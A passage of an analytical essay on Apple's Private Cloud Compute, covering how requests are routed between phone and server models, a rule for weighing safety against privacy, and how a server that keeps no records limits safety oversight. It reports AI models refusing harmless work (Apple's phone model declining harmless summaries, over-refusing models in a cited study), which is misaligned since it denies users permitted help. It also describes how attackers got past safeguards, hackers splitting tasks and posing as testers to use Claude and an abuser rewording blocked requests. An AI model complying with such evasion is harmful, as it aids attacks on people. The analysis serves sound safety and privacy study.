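The woman's notes about doses and drinking would have stayed on that Mac if she had asked for proofreading, but gone to PCC if she had asked for a summary. The notes are equally sensitive either way, so the task made the difference. Difficulty explains much of the pattern, since a program can proofread a few sentences at a time but has to process the whole text to summarize it. Image generation is also demanding but stayed local, presumably because Apple had put a suitable image model on the device.

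A table by Dittmar and colleagues shows that Mail produced its automatic previews on the device. This contradicts their claim that all of a user's emails go to a PCC node to be summarized once Apple Intelligence is on.

Their two findings about control are better supported. The software chose between local and server models in the background without telling the user, and there was no setting to use local models only. In December 2024, *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* had asked whether users would know each time they invoked Apple Intelligence. More than a year later, users did not know when they were invoking PCC.

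### What changed in 2026

Apple released a rebuilt Siri, called Siri AI, with iOS 27 in September 2026, at first through a waitlist. Apple also replaced the models behind Apple Intelligence with a family of five (AFM stands for Apple Foundation Model):

| Model | Where it runs | Role |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Updated version of the 3-billion-parameter model |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most capable devices | The 20-billion-parameter model, used for dictation and more expressive voices, among other things |
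| AFM 3 Cloud | PCC on Apple silicon | General-purpose server model |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | PCC on Apple silicon | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | PCC on Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and agentic tool use |

This list separates the two kinds of server more clearly than Apple's security announcement did. A request goes to Google's data centers when Apple's software assigns it to AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Apple has not published an exact rule for choosing between that model and AFM 3 Cloud.

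A component called the system orchestrator now coordinates requests. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, explained it at a briefing reported in Hindustan Times' *Inside Apple’s AI architecture* (2026). For the sedative question, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The orchestrator searches an index on the phone for relevant notes and messages. It can also use whatever is on the screen.
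2. Models on the phone interpret the request.
3. If the request seems to need more intelligence than those models have, the orchestrator contacts a model on PCC.

In its announcement of Siri AI, Apple (2026) stresses that the index works entirely on the device, but this describes only the search. To answer the woman's question, a PCC model needs the notes and messages that the search found, so the phone has to send them. The local search also limits how well the server model can answer. If the search misses the message saying that she takes the painkiller, even the strongest model will answer without that information.

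Where a request is processed also depends on the device. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second shot with help from Google and Nvidia* (2026) reports that AFM 3 Core Advanced needs 12 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the standard iPhone 17. On devices that can't run the model, many features work only through PCC. Someone with a cheaper phone could therefore have to send private text to a server for a request that a more expensive phone would handle locally.

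An update can also change whether a request leaves the device. Image generation stayed on the Mac when Dittmar's team tested it, but Apple says in a privacy notice dated September 14, 2026 that Image Playground sends the user's description to PCC. Someone who confirmed in 2025 that these descriptions stayed local would have been wrong to assume so a year later, even if they had changed nothing themselves.

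### Apple's criterion is difficulty

Apple says in the same notice that it may use PCC for tasks needing "more computational power than your device can provide on its own". Federighi gave a similar explanation, and the feature table is consistent with it. The available evidence suggests that routing depends on the type of task, its difficulty, and which models the device can run.

There is no evidence that Apple's system routes requests based on privacy or safety. Neither the notice nor Federighi's reported explanation mentions the sensitivity of the content or the harm that a bad answer could do. Apple uses a safety taxonomy to identify "sensitive content", but describes it as a guide to how its models respond, not where they run. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* found no documentation that Apple Intelligence handled data differently for users of Advanced Data Protection,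 the optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of a user's iCloud data. Apple might still have an unpublished rule, and Dittmar and colleagues do not report testing whether different content changed the route for the same feature.

Routing by difficulty can coincidentally match routing by safety. The woman's full question requires a long context and some reasoning, so it would probably go to a server, as it would under routing by safety. If she asked only, "Can I take two of these tonight?", the question might seem easy enough for the small model to answer on the phone, although a wrong answer would be just as dangerous. A difficult question about tax law would go to a server even if nobody's health depended on it.

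### When the developer decides

Until 2026, other companies' apps could not use PCC. In a developer session that June, Apple (2026) showed how to move a feature from the on-device model to PCC by changing one line of code. The on-device model accepts 4,096 tokens at a time, or 8,192 on newer devices running iOS 27, while the PCC model accepts 32,768. The PCC model can also reason before it answers, at three levels of depth.

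Apple pays for the computing but limits which developers can use it. According to Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute*, developers must belong to the App Store Small Business Program and have fewer than two million first-time downloads. A developer who outgrows these limits has six months to switch to something else.

Apple advises developers to choose a model by measuring how well each one performs their task, and to consider context size, reasoning, daily limits and whether the feature has to work offline. On privacy, it says only that the two models "both offer privacy". A developer writing a diary app could reasonably conclude that privacy is no reason to prefer the local model, but that assumes PCC is as private as the phone.

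Each user has a daily allowance on PCC, which is higher for subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service. An app might therefore give the woman the stronger model in the morning, then refuse her request or fall back to the weaker model in the evening. Apple says it counts PCC requests against the user's iCloud account, but does not explain in the session how the count works alongside PCC's anonymous tokens. A running total would show how often she used the service, but not what she asked.

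Developers can also use other companies' models, which have different privacy terms, and can switch models during a conversation. Apple's framework leaves all these choices to the developer, and users can choose only if the developer gives them that option.

### The server model of early 2026

Sending a request to PCC exposes it to some extra risk, so it matters how much better the answer is. The best independent evidence comes from Dittmar and colleagues, who sent the server model more than 40,000 test requests between December 2025 and early March 2026. Apple offered no general chat interface to PCC, so the researchers turned off two security features on a test Mac and wrote their own chat program.

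Dittmar and colleagues tested the model on MMLU in two ways. In the first, they showed it five questions with answers before each test question, as Apple had done in 2024, and it scored slightly below Apple's published results. In the second, they gave it no examples and let it reason step by step. Its accuracy rose significantly, to between the scores Apple had published in 2024 and 2025.

The gap between PCC and the best models was larger. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which topped the public leaderboard the team used, scored 16.7 to 22.8 points higher there than PCC did in the team's tests. The comparison is approximate because it is unclear from the leaderboard how its testers prompted the models. The team also had to guess some of PCC's settings, so Apple's own features may get better results from the same model.

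The gap widened on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with more answer choices. On biology and health questions, the model tended to give several answers when instructed to give one. On engineering, physics and chemistry questions, it more often got stuck in reasoning loops, gave garbled answers or gave none. In a typical loop, the user would have waited 22 seconds without getting an answer.

Another of their tests, a personality questionnaire, is more relevant to the sedative question. The model tended to agree with whatever statement it was given, including both that it preferred working in teams and that it preferred working alone. A multiple-choice exam doesn't reveal this weakness, which could matter a great deal to someone who hopes to hear that a double dose is safe.

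In early 2026, PCC's server model was probably better than the on-device model, since it scored much higher on MMLU in Apple's own 2025 figures. But it was well short of the best available models, so a user who cared most about getting the right answer had a reason to paste her notes into a less private service, where Apple's protections would not apply.

### The models that replaced it

These results are for a model that Apple has since replaced, and nobody appears to have published comparable tests of its successors. In June 2026, Apple reported that its own human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answer on 64.7% of text prompts and the 2025 server model's on 8.7%. They preferred AFM 3 Core's answer on 45.6% and the previous phone model's on 23.3%.

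AFM 3 Cloud Pro improved on AFM 3 Cloud by about 10% in overall satisfaction with text and by 14% in math. These figures are relative, and Apple did not publish the starting score. A 10% improvement would raise the number of answers that satisfied graders from 50 to 55 out of every 100, or from 80 to 88.

The graders' preferences are good evidence that the new models are better than the old ones, especially on the server. But Apple did not publish a comparison between a phone model and a server model, which a user would need to judge what she gains by letting a request leave the phone. Both kinds of model have improved, so the 2025 MMLU gap between them is no longer a reliable guide.

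Apple's head of AI, Amar Subramanya, said AFM 3 Cloud Pro is comparable in quality to Google's best Gemini models. The Next Web (2026) noted that no independent benchmark had confirmed this. The claim is plausible because Google helped build the model. Macworld's Jason Cross, cited by 9to5Mac, concluded that AFM 3 Cloud Pro is essentially Google's standard model, probably trained on different data. But Federighi said Apple uses none of the models Google provides to its own customers.

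Less is known about AFM 3 Core Advanced, the best phone model. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) lists its benchmark performance as undisclosed. Apple promised a technical report with benchmarks for the summer, but there was no clear sign of it by October.

### What the user can control

In June 2026, someone asked in the Apple developer forum thread *Apple Intelligence Management* whether an organization could allow Apple Intelligence only when it ran on the device. An Apple product manager replied that Apple provides no way to do this. Organizations can instead turn off individual features that may use PCC. They would have to keep track of which features those are, since one that runs locally today might use PCC after the next release.

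The controls that Apple does offer work differently:

- **Blocking an app.** iOS 27.2, released in October 2026, added a list called Excluded Apps. BGR's *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access* explains that Siri AI can't use data from the apps on it. An earlier setting stops Siri from searching a particular app's content. As Engadget's *Siri can index more of your personal data* describes, Siri then reports that it can't find the messages, even if the user asks for them directly.
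- **Reading a report afterwards.** The user can turn on a log of requests sent to PCC and export it as a file. It covers requests that have already left the device.
- **Answering a prompt.** 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026) found that Apple asks permission before some features send data to Google Cloud, including shape generation in its iWork office apps. 9to5Mac connects the prompt with PCC's expansion, though Apple has not described it as a general control over PCC.
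- **Turning everything off.** A guide from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026) describes a switch for Apple Intelligence as a whole, without stating which system version it covers. Manual do Usuário's *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27* reported that the first test version of iOS 27 had no such switch. It is unclear whether the final release does.

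Blocking an app could be the worst choice for the woman. If she excludes Messages, the message about her painkiller stays on the phone, but no model, including the local one, can use it. Her question might still go to PCC, and the answer would be less safe without that information. She may want a model to read her messages without sending them anywhere, but none of these controls offers that.

She could keep the request on her phone by disconnecting from the internet before asking, because PCC needs a connection and Apple's local models do not. Anything else that uses the network would also be unavailable. That this works suggests a local-only setting is technically feasible, although features with no local version would stop working.

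The user bears the consequences if PCC fails, which is a reason to offer a setting that turns it off. A lawyer with a client's documents, or a woman whose former partner works in a data center, may reasonably accept a worse answer to avoid even a small risk. Apple could argue that the setting is unnecessary because PCC is private enough that nobody needs to refuse it. Many people might also turn PCC off without realizing that their answers would get worse. Frequent prompts have a similar drawback, since people soon learn to approve them without reading. These are good reasons to keep PCC on by default and to explain how turning it off affects answers, but they are weaker reasons for offering no choice.

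On-device processing is private partly because it lets people keep their data on the device, and better server security cannot replace that control. Attestation lets the woman's phone reject a server running unapproved software, but it does not let her keep her data from a server that passes the check.

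## Whether private escalation removes the conflict between privacy and safety

The woman's notes are most private if they stay on her phone, but a stronger model on a server may answer her question about the sedative more safely. Private Cloud Compute is meant to give her both privacy and the safer answer. Whether it can depends on how much privacy she gives up by using it and how much safer the server's answer is.

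### Where the conflict comes from

The conflict follows from three claims:

1. A sensitive request should stay on the device.
2. A risky request should go to a stronger model on a server.
3. Some requests are both sensitive and risky.

When a request is both, an assistant can't follow both rules, so one of them has to give way.

Requests that are both private and high-stakes are common, because people often get hurt in the parts of life they keep private. Someone might ask about chest pains, a violent partner or a debt he has hidden from his family. Other requests have only one of these qualities. A love letter is private, but a bad rewrite is unlikely to cause serious harm. A wrong answer about whether a wild mushroom is edible could be dangerous, though the question is hardly private.

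Apple designed PCC to make sending sensitive requests to the cloud less risky, which would weaken the case for keeping them on the device. But PCC's privacy protections don't make the stronger model's answers safer, and if those answers are no safer than the on-device model's, there is no reason to send the request.

### A rule for deciding when to escalate

How private a server has to be depends on what the user gains by using it. A simple rule compares the two:

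Escalate when (local failure rate − server failure rate) × harm > privacy cost.

A failure here is an answer that would hurt the user if she acted on it. The privacy risk is the expected harm from sending the request, measured on the same scale as the harm from a failure.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the phone's model would answer 8% of questions like hers dangerously, the server's model would do so for 3%, and each dangerous answer does 100 units of harm. Escalation then reduces the expected harm from 8 units to 3, a gain of 5. The question should stay on the phone if sending it to an ordinary cloud service does 8 units of privacy harm, but it should go to a private server if that reduces the privacy harm to 1.

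The expected privacy harm is the chance of exposure multiplied by the harm exposure would do. If exposing her notes would do 200 units of harm, an expected harm of 8 means a 4% chance of exposure, and an expected harm of 1 means a 0.5% chance.

| Request and server | Local failure | Server failure | Harm | Benefit | Privacy cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedative question, ordinary cloud | 8% | 3% | 100 | 5 | 8 | Keep |
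| Sedative question, private server | 8% | 3% | 100 | 5 | 1 | Send |
| Rewording a diary entry, private server | 8% | 3% | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Keep |
| Sedative question, private server with a model no safer than the phone's | 8% | 8% | 100 | 0 | 1 | Keep |

Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for PCC, so the rule can't settle real cases by calculation. It is useful mainly for separating disagreements about how well the server protects data from disagreements about how good its model is, which people easily confuse.

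### Should privacy have a price?

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, develop a fuller version of this calculation for organizations that deploy language models. They subtract the costs of computing, retries, human review and expected failures from the value of correct answers. But they would object to weighing the woman's privacy against her life on one scale.

They put a price only on failures like a mistaken refund. For a severe clinical error or a disclosure of sensitive personal data, they set a maximum acceptable probability instead. They also limit how much private data may cross a permitted boundary, and no gain elsewhere can make up for breaking these limits.

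In the sedative example, a 5% limit on dangerous answers would rule out the phone's model, and a ban on sending health data to outside servers would rule out the server's model. The assistant would then have to decline or refer her to a person. PCC could resolve this, but only if whoever set the ban decided that PCC didn't count as an outside server.

Some users, such as a lawyer who has promised a client that nothing will leave his phone, are better served by hard limits than by trade-offs between privacy and convenience. For most people, hard limits seem too crude, because a request just inside a limit may be almost identical to one just outside it, and anyone who carries a phone already accepts some risk of exposure for convenience.

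### What Apple has published about safety

The rule depends on how much the failure rates of the phone's model and the server's model differ, so the most useful evidence would come from giving both the same risky questions. Apple has published little evidence of this kind.

In 2024, human graders compared how often Apple's models and their competitors produced harmful content. Cult of Mac reported that Apple's on-device model did so nearly half as often as the next best model, and that the server model did more than 4.5 times better than OpenAI's GPT-4. These results compare each Apple model with outside competitors, so they don't show how Apple's two models compare with each other. The graders were also looking for content such as hate, violence and illegal material, so they might well have passed a polite but wrong answer about a sedative.

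By 2025, Apple had divided its list of sensitive subjects into 6 categories and 58 subcategories, which it used to test how its models summarized, brainstormed and answered questions. Apple published the models' scores on knowledge and math but no failure rates from the safety tests.

Apple said in June 2026 that its latest models showed "significant progress" on its responsible AI principles, again without giving figures. Its graders also assessed truthfulness, which is closer to what the woman needs, but Apple did not report those results separately.

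### An audit of the phone's model

The evidence about the phone's model on its own is better. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple offers to app developers, alongside three open models of similar size from Google, Meta and Mistral.

Apple's model confidently invented an answer to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. The other three models did so for 26%, 13% and 7%. Apple's model almost never refused to answer 150 similar questions that did have answers, so it was not cautious in general. It was bad at detecting when a question should not get a straight answer.

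The model also rated its confidence at about 99% almost regardless of whether it was right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, someone who picked the more confident one would be right only 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. On factual questions, 68% of its answers were both confident and wrong.

The wrong answers also looked like the right ones. The researchers trained a program to tell them apart using 15 features a user could see, including length, hedging and readability, and it did barely better than chance. So the woman could not rely on an answer's tone to tell whether it was wrong.

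The model did much better at summarizing, which is one of the tasks Apple built it for. Another AI model graded the summaries and found the model faithful to the source in 86% of cases, the best result of the four. But it refused to summarize 18% of the texts, all of them harmless, while the other models refused none. Apple's more permissive setting made almost no difference.

A question about medication could easily contain a false premise. If the woman asks, "Now that the painkiller has worn off, can I take two?" when her notes show that she took one an hour ago, a good assistant has to correct her before it answers. The audit suggests that the phone's model may not correct her, although the researchers did not test medical questions or premises that a user's own notes contradict.

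Apple has said the model is not meant for general knowledge, so its poor results on trivia are not surprising. The researchers did not record which version of the operating system they used, and Apple may since have replaced the model. They also did not test the server model. Dittmar and colleagues did, but they used different tests, so the difference between the two sets of results would be meaningless.

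### Are larger models safer?

Research on other companies' models gives some support to the idea that larger models are safer. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) covers 15 families of small models and 12 kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get a model to break its own rules). Even without a jailbreak, 37.3% of the models complied with over half of the harmful requests.

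In the StableLM family, two versions with 1.6 billion parameters complied with 76% and 61% of direct requests, roughly four times the rate of the 12-billion-parameter version. But two other small-model families, Llama-3.2 and Phi-3, resisted attacks considerably better than most, so training matters as well as size.

These tests measure whether a model will help someone who asks for something harmful. The woman's request is innocent, and the danger is that the model misses the painkiller in her messages and gets the answer wrong. A model could make that mistake even if it refused every request for a bomb recipe.

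Larger models are also not better on every measure. In a test with identical résumés under different names, Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's server model declined to choose between the candidates. When forced to choose, it always picked the first one listed. The researchers contrast this with a Bloomberg investigation in which ChatGPT showed racial preferences when ranking equally qualified candidates. Apple's model scored much lower than the leading models on academic questions but apparently did better on this kind of fairness.

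A model can also look safe because it refuses too much. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compared 44 models and found that the one with the least harmful output refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A refusal might protect the woman from a wrong answer, but she might then get one from a website instead.

The decision rule still holds, because it requires comparing the models on the kind of request in question, not ranking them in general. The server will probably do better on the full sedative question, because its model can take in more of her notes and reason about them. The gap could be much smaller for a short question that already contains every relevant fact.

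### Sending less of the request

Some researchers try to avoid the conflict by making a risky request less sensitive before it leaves the device.

*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that assesses how sensitive the names, places and other details in a prompt are, then chooses between the cloud, the device and a combination of the two. In the combined mode, the device randomly alters sensitive details so that the cloud can't determine the originals with certainty. The cloud's model writes an outline of an answer, and the small model on the device completes it using the real details.

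This could work well for a letter of complaint. It would be risky for the sedative question, because the sensitive details (the drugs, the doses and the alcohol) also determine the answer. If the device changed the name of the painkiller, the outline might be about a combination that is safe. The small model, which she was trying not to rely on, would then have to catch the mistake.

*PAAC* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that replaces each sensitive value with a labeled placeholder, so the text sent to the cloud model might show that a message comes from a person without revealing who. The model on the device proposes what to hide. A conventional program then makes the substitutions and reverses them when the cloud's instructions come back, so the system doesn't rely on a language model to restore the right values. On three benchmarks, the system raised average accuracy by 15 to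 36% over earlier designs that split work between device and cloud, and it reduced leakage by a factor of two to six.

Placeholders have the same limit, since a model given only "drug A" and "drug B" can't be used to check whether she should take them together. But her sister's name, her doctor's name and her pharmacy don't affect the answer, so the phone could hide them with little downside. This would complement PCC, which can keep her identity out of a request's metadata but not out of its text.

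A router can create its own privacy problem. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a routing service placed between users and several companies' models sees the prompts. The paper adapts routing to multi-party computation, so that the router can choose a model without any one machine reading the request. Apple avoids this risk because its software chooses on the device.

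### Can the phone recognize a risky request?

Safety-driven routing may rely on the weaker model to detect when the stronger one is needed. If the weaker model can't interpret a question correctly, it may also fail to detect that the question is dangerous.

Suppose a phone receives 1,000 risky requests and the failure rates are 8% on the phone and 3% on the server, as before. Answering every request on the phone would produce 80 dangerous answers, and sending every request to the server would produce 30. If the phone recognizes and sends 800 of the requests but misses 200 at random, the server would give 24 dangerous answers and the phone 16, for a total of 40. Escalation would therefore prevent 40 of the 50 dangerous answers it could have prevented if the phone had recognized every risky request.

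But the misses are unlikely to be random. If the phone fails to identify "two of these" as a reference to a sedative, it is likely both to keep the question on the device and to answer it badly. Suppose half of the phone's 80 dangerous answers would have come from the 200 requests it misses. The total would then be 24 plus 40, or 64, and routing would have prevented only 16 of the 50.

*SafeRoute* (2025) addresses a version of this problem. Many services use a "guard" model to flag harmful prompts, and a small guard misses some that a larger one catches. *SafeRoute* trains a router to predict which prompts the small guard will get wrong, and sends only those to the larger one. Its example uses guards with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The larger one would barely fit on most phones, so a phone might have to send a request to a server to determine whether the request should be escalated.

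Learned routers also do worse on unfamiliar requests. Bhatti and Vaddina trained routers on some categories of harmful request and tested them on others. With two models to choose from, always using the model that had looked safer in training led to harmful output in 23.0% of tests. The router lowered this by only 0.7 percentage points on average. In 91% of the two-model comparisons, it sent every unfamiliar request to the model that had looked safer. It did considerably better when the test requests resembled its training requests.

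That study did not test a phone model and its server counterpart, and the harm it examined was compliance with bad requests, not bad advice. Still, the result suggests that a safety router on a phone might often end up sending every request to the server. With an ordinary cloud service, that would give up all the privacy of on-device processing. It would be much less worrying if the server really were private.

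This is the best answer to the objection for PCC, because a small privacy loss lets the phone send a request when in doubt. If a failure has a harm of 100 and sending the request has a privacy loss of 1, escalation is worthwhile if the server's failure rate is more than one percentage point lower than the phone's. With a privacy loss of 8, the gap must exceed eight points, so even a server that never failed would not justify sending the sedative question. The phone can therefore estimate the risk much less accurately when the server is private.

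The phone can also decide to escalate after the cheaper model has begun work. Abbas and colleagues recommend allowing this because a request may look easy until the evidence turns out to be missing or contradictory. Even if the woman asks only, "Can I take two of these tonight?", a simple list of dangerous combinations could trigger escalation once the phone's search finds a sedative, an opioid and a record of drinking.

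Asking the local model the same question several times is another way to detect unreliable answers. Pandey and colleagues had Apple's phone model answer each question five times and withheld the answer if the five disagreed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, this reduced the rate of confidently invented answers from 75% to 3%. On factual questions, the accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 43% to 83%.

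The method takes a lot of computation because the phone has to generate five answers to each question. The model also kept its answers to only 28% of factual questions, so if the phone escalated the rest, nearly three-quarters of them would leave the device. Disagreement among the answers also indicates uncertainty rather than danger. If the model wrongly told the woman five times that a double dose was fine, the question would stay on the phone.

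### The remaining privacy cost

PCC reduces the privacy risk of escalating a request but does not remove it, because a software flaw, a physical attack on a server or identifying details in the text could still expose the user. Escalation is reasonable when its benefit outweighs the remaining risk, so the phone should still handle requests itself when the server would do little better.

Choosing what to send based on risk could slightly reduce privacy. The outside company that relays requests to Apple can see when a network address sends one. If phones escalated only dangerous questions, every request would suggest that someone at that address was in trouble. Apple currently escalates difficult tasks, which hides this because the traffic also includes requests for summaries and tables.

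Using the strongest model may also sacrifice the most privacy. Apple runs AFM 3 Cloud Pro in Google's data centers, where there is less public evidence about the protections than for Apple's own servers. An assistant choosing between the phone, Apple's servers and Google's should pick the one with the lowest total of expected harm and privacy loss. Suppose the phone's model fails on 8% of questions of some kind, the model on Apple's servers on 4%, and the one on Google's on 3%. If each percentage point counts as one unit of harm, and the privacy losses are 0, 1 and 3 units, the totals are 8, 5 and 6. The assistant should then use the second-best model, on Apple's servers. If the privacy loss on Google's servers were also 1, the total there would be 4, and the assistant should use the strongest model.

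The harm from a loss of privacy also varies from person to person. A journalist with a confidential source has more to lose from a small chance of exposure than someone asking about a recipe, and the phone can't reliably distinguish between them. An estimate of the average harm could be right for most users but far too low for the journalist.

### When the request can't leave

Some people will refuse to send anything, whatever the result of the calculation. Others will have no connection or will have used up their daily PCC allowance. Private escalation doesn't help any of them, so the phone's model still has to be as safe as it can be on its own.

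One approach is to have the small model recognize the kind of request and handle it differently. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) describes a system that compares each request with a database of examples written by whoever deploys the model. A language model uses the closest examples to infer the user's intent, and the system then adds suitable instructions for the model that writes the reply. If the request suggests a risk of self-harm, for instance, the instructions mention that risk so that the reply can address it.

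A developer could write similar instructions for questions about medication, so that the phone's model never approves a dose and tells the woman not to take more until she has spoken to a pharmacist or doctor. A small model can say this offline, and that answer is far safer than a confident "yes". Abbas and colleagues similarly recommend that an offline medical assistant stick to a narrow range of subjects, show how current its information is, decline readily and refer patients to a clinician.

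This weakens the case for escalation, because if a cautious referral is good enough, the phone only has to detect a risky request, not send it to a stronger model. But a referral is less useful at two in the morning, when the pharmacy is closed and she can't sleep. People also learn to ignore an assistant that gives the same warning about everything. A stronger model could identify the painkiller as the problem, which would give her a much better reason not to take the second pill than a general warning would.

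### A better answer and a record of it

If the woman is online and willing to use PCC, it probably removes most of the conflict between privacy and safety for her question. The chance of exposure appears small, and the server model is more likely than the on-device model to account for the painkiller. The claim about the model is less certain, because far more public evidence exists about how PCC protects her question than about how safely its current models would answer it.

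The decision rule includes only one benefit of escalation, a better answer. Escalation to an ordinary server can also make oversight possible, which means using records kept after a request has ended to detect, investigate or act on misuse or failure. A private server can provide the full benefit of a better answer, because deleting her question afterwards doesn't make the answer worse. But oversight normally depends on the records that Apple designed PCC not to keep.

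## Safety oversight when the server keeps no records

If an assistant tells the woman that she can safely double her dose and she ends up in the hospital, someone should find out what went wrong. Staff at an ordinary cloud service could look up the conversation, see that the model had missed the painkiller, and test whether a change fixes the mistake. Apple can't do that for a PCC request because it has no copy of the conversation and no way to tell which request was hers.

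### What ordinary providers do with conversations

The companies behind Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude store chat histories and use them to improve their models, according to Dittmar and colleagues. According to a techyes article (2026), Anthropic uses Claude conversations for training by default and says it keeps them in "de-identified" form for up to five years. It deletes recordings of spoken prompts but keeps the transcripts.

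Stored conversations also help a provider enforce its rules. Its staff can look for users who repeatedly ask for help with harmful tasks and suspend their accounts. They can also trace a bad answer to its cause, then use the exchange to test the next model.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The hackers had split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude they were testing a company's defenses. A filter that examined each request separately could easily have approved many of those tasks. Anthropic's investigators spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as they found them.

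The woman's questions might also form a pattern. If she asked about her dose every night for two weeks and the amount kept rising, that would be more worrying than any single question. An ordinary provider has the information to notice this, though it may not use it.

### What PCC rules out

Apple's ban on keeping user data applies even to debugging. After the June 2026 announcements, techyes reported that under Apple's privacy policy, the company collects limited information, such as the size of a request and how long it takes, but nothing about the content or the result.

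Deletion keeps Apple's staff from reviewing old conversations, and anonymity would keep them from connecting one to an account even if they had a copy. The effect on each safety task is roughly this:

| Safety task | Ordinary cloud assistant | PCC as Apple describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | Yes | Yes |
| Limit heavy use | By account | By anonymous token |
| Suspend someone for repeated harmful requests | Yes, from the account's history | Not at present, though Apple has left room for it |
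| Investigate a bad answer | Yes, from the stored conversation | Only if the user supplies a copy |
| Test safeguards on real conversations | Yes | Only on conversations that people volunteer |
| Notice that answers are getting worse | Yes, by sampling conversations | Partly, from operating metrics and outside tests |

PCC's openness to researchers doesn't fill these gaps. Apple says it will consider a reward for any security issue with a significant impact on PCC, even one outside its published categories. But if an untampered model on a secure node gives the woman dangerous advice, there is no security issue to report.

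The lack of records may matter more as assistants begin to act for their users. Apple also applies its stateless computation rule to agentic tasks on Google's servers. If an assistant misreads a request and emails the woman's notes to her employer, the email still exists, but PCC has deleted the information the model was using when it chose the recipient, so an investigator couldn't work out why it made the mistake.

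### Safeguards within one request

A node can read a request while answering it, so statelessness doesn't prevent safety checks before the node deletes the data. Software can screen the prompt before the model processes it, the model can decline to answer, and a further check can screen the answer before the node sends it back.

Apple has documented these safeguards most clearly for the phone's own model. Its developer session *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* covers the framework that apps use, which screens the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and the model's calls to other tools. The framework then screens the answer, in case something harmful got past the earlier checks.

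When a check fails, the app receives an error. Ziqiao Chen of Apple explains in the forum thread *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3* that the error means the prompt might contain "sensitive or unsafe content". In another thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple engineer warns developers that the model itself may still refuse to answer after they turn these filters off. Apple considers turning them off appropriate only in some cases.

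Apple has published less about the server. The server model presumably refuses some requests too, because training shapes how a model responds wherever it runs. The contents page of Apple's security guide, as copied by ConductAtlas, lists a Private Filter Service inside PCC that answers "probabilistic membership queries", which check whether an item is on a list, with a small chance of error. The contents page doesn't give the service's purpose. Apple might use it to check for forbidden phrases or for something unrelated to safety. Apple does not appear to have said which content checks run on PCC nodes and which run on the phone.

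An error message would be a poor response to the sedative question. If the app displayed it as "Something went wrong", the woman would get no warning and might take the second pill anyway. A much better response would tell her not to take it and give her the number of a poison center or a crisis line. The node could also attach a label that makes the phone display such a number even if the model left it out. The phone could store that label and use it to respond more carefully the next night, without Apple learning anything.

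### When someone tries again

Suppose the woman's former partner asks how much of her sedative he could put in her wine without her noticing. A good filter would block the question. If he then rewords it and sends it as a new request, PCC processes it with no record of the first.

If the filter caught 95% of such attempts and each attempt were independent, he would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer in 20 tries (1 − 0.95²⁰). Suspending him after three refusals would reduce that chance to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Real attempts aren't independent, since he would learn from each refusal, and he might open a second account after a suspension. Still, keeping a record of refusals can make the same filter much more effective.

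PCC's Multi-Turn Agent keeps some information between messages in a conversation, so it might detect several attempts at misuse in a row. A user could avoid this by starting a new conversation, unless the agent also keeps information between conversations.

His phone could count the refusals instead, and stop sending requests after the third. That would keep the count private and stop most people, but not someone who could send requests from a modified Mac, as Dittmar's team did.

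### Tokens as an abuse control

Apple can already use its anonymous tokens to limit how much a device uses PCC. Dittmar and colleagues explain that the Token Granting Service can blocklist a token-granting token (TGT), so the device can't use it to get more one-time tokens (OTTs). They suspect that a program periodically checks how often each TGT is used to get new OTTs, which would explain why Apple disabled some TGTs well after the heavy use began. Zhou and colleagues put the daily allowance at roughly several million tokens of text per user.

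These limits depend on the volume of requests, regardless of content. A person who sends thousands of harmless requests for summaries would reach them, while the former partner needs only 20 requests. According to Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute*, someone who reaches the daily quota for apps can wait for it to refresh or pay for a higher tier, so the quota isn't a punishment either.

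To block people for what they ask, Apple would need something that connects a request to later ones. The TGT inside each encrypted request could do this, and Apple has said that it may use it against abuse in future. Apple hasn't described how such a system would work, but a simple version might look like this:

1. A filter on the node decides that a request is abusive.
2. The node sends the TGT, but not the request, to the Token Granting Service.
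3. The service adds a strike to that TGT.
4. After the third strike, it stops giving the TGT new OTTs.

Even this system would weaken two of PCC's promises. Information about the content of a request would leave the node, since anyone who saw the strike would know that the owner of that TGT had asked something forbidden. The service would also have to keep a record of the strike after the request ended. To detect a third offense, it would have to link the first two to the same device, and it could use the same identifier to link innocent requests.

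The ban might not last long either. Apple designed the blind signatures to prevent the Identity Service from linking a TGT to a user's account, so the service couldn't refuse the former partner a replacement for his banned TGT.

Mistakes would be hard to correct. Zhou and colleagues showed that a thief's use of a stolen token counts against its owner. Under a strike system, the owner could also lose access because of the thief's questions. If she appealed, Apple would have no conversation to examine, and she couldn't prove that she hadn't sent the requests.

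### Counting without linking

The conflict between privacy and enforcement is older than PCC. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, addressed it in a draft on anonymous tokens, *Private Access Tokens* (2021). The draft notes that people who hide their network address may lose access to services, because a service might be unable to enforce its policies "without a stable and unique client identifier".

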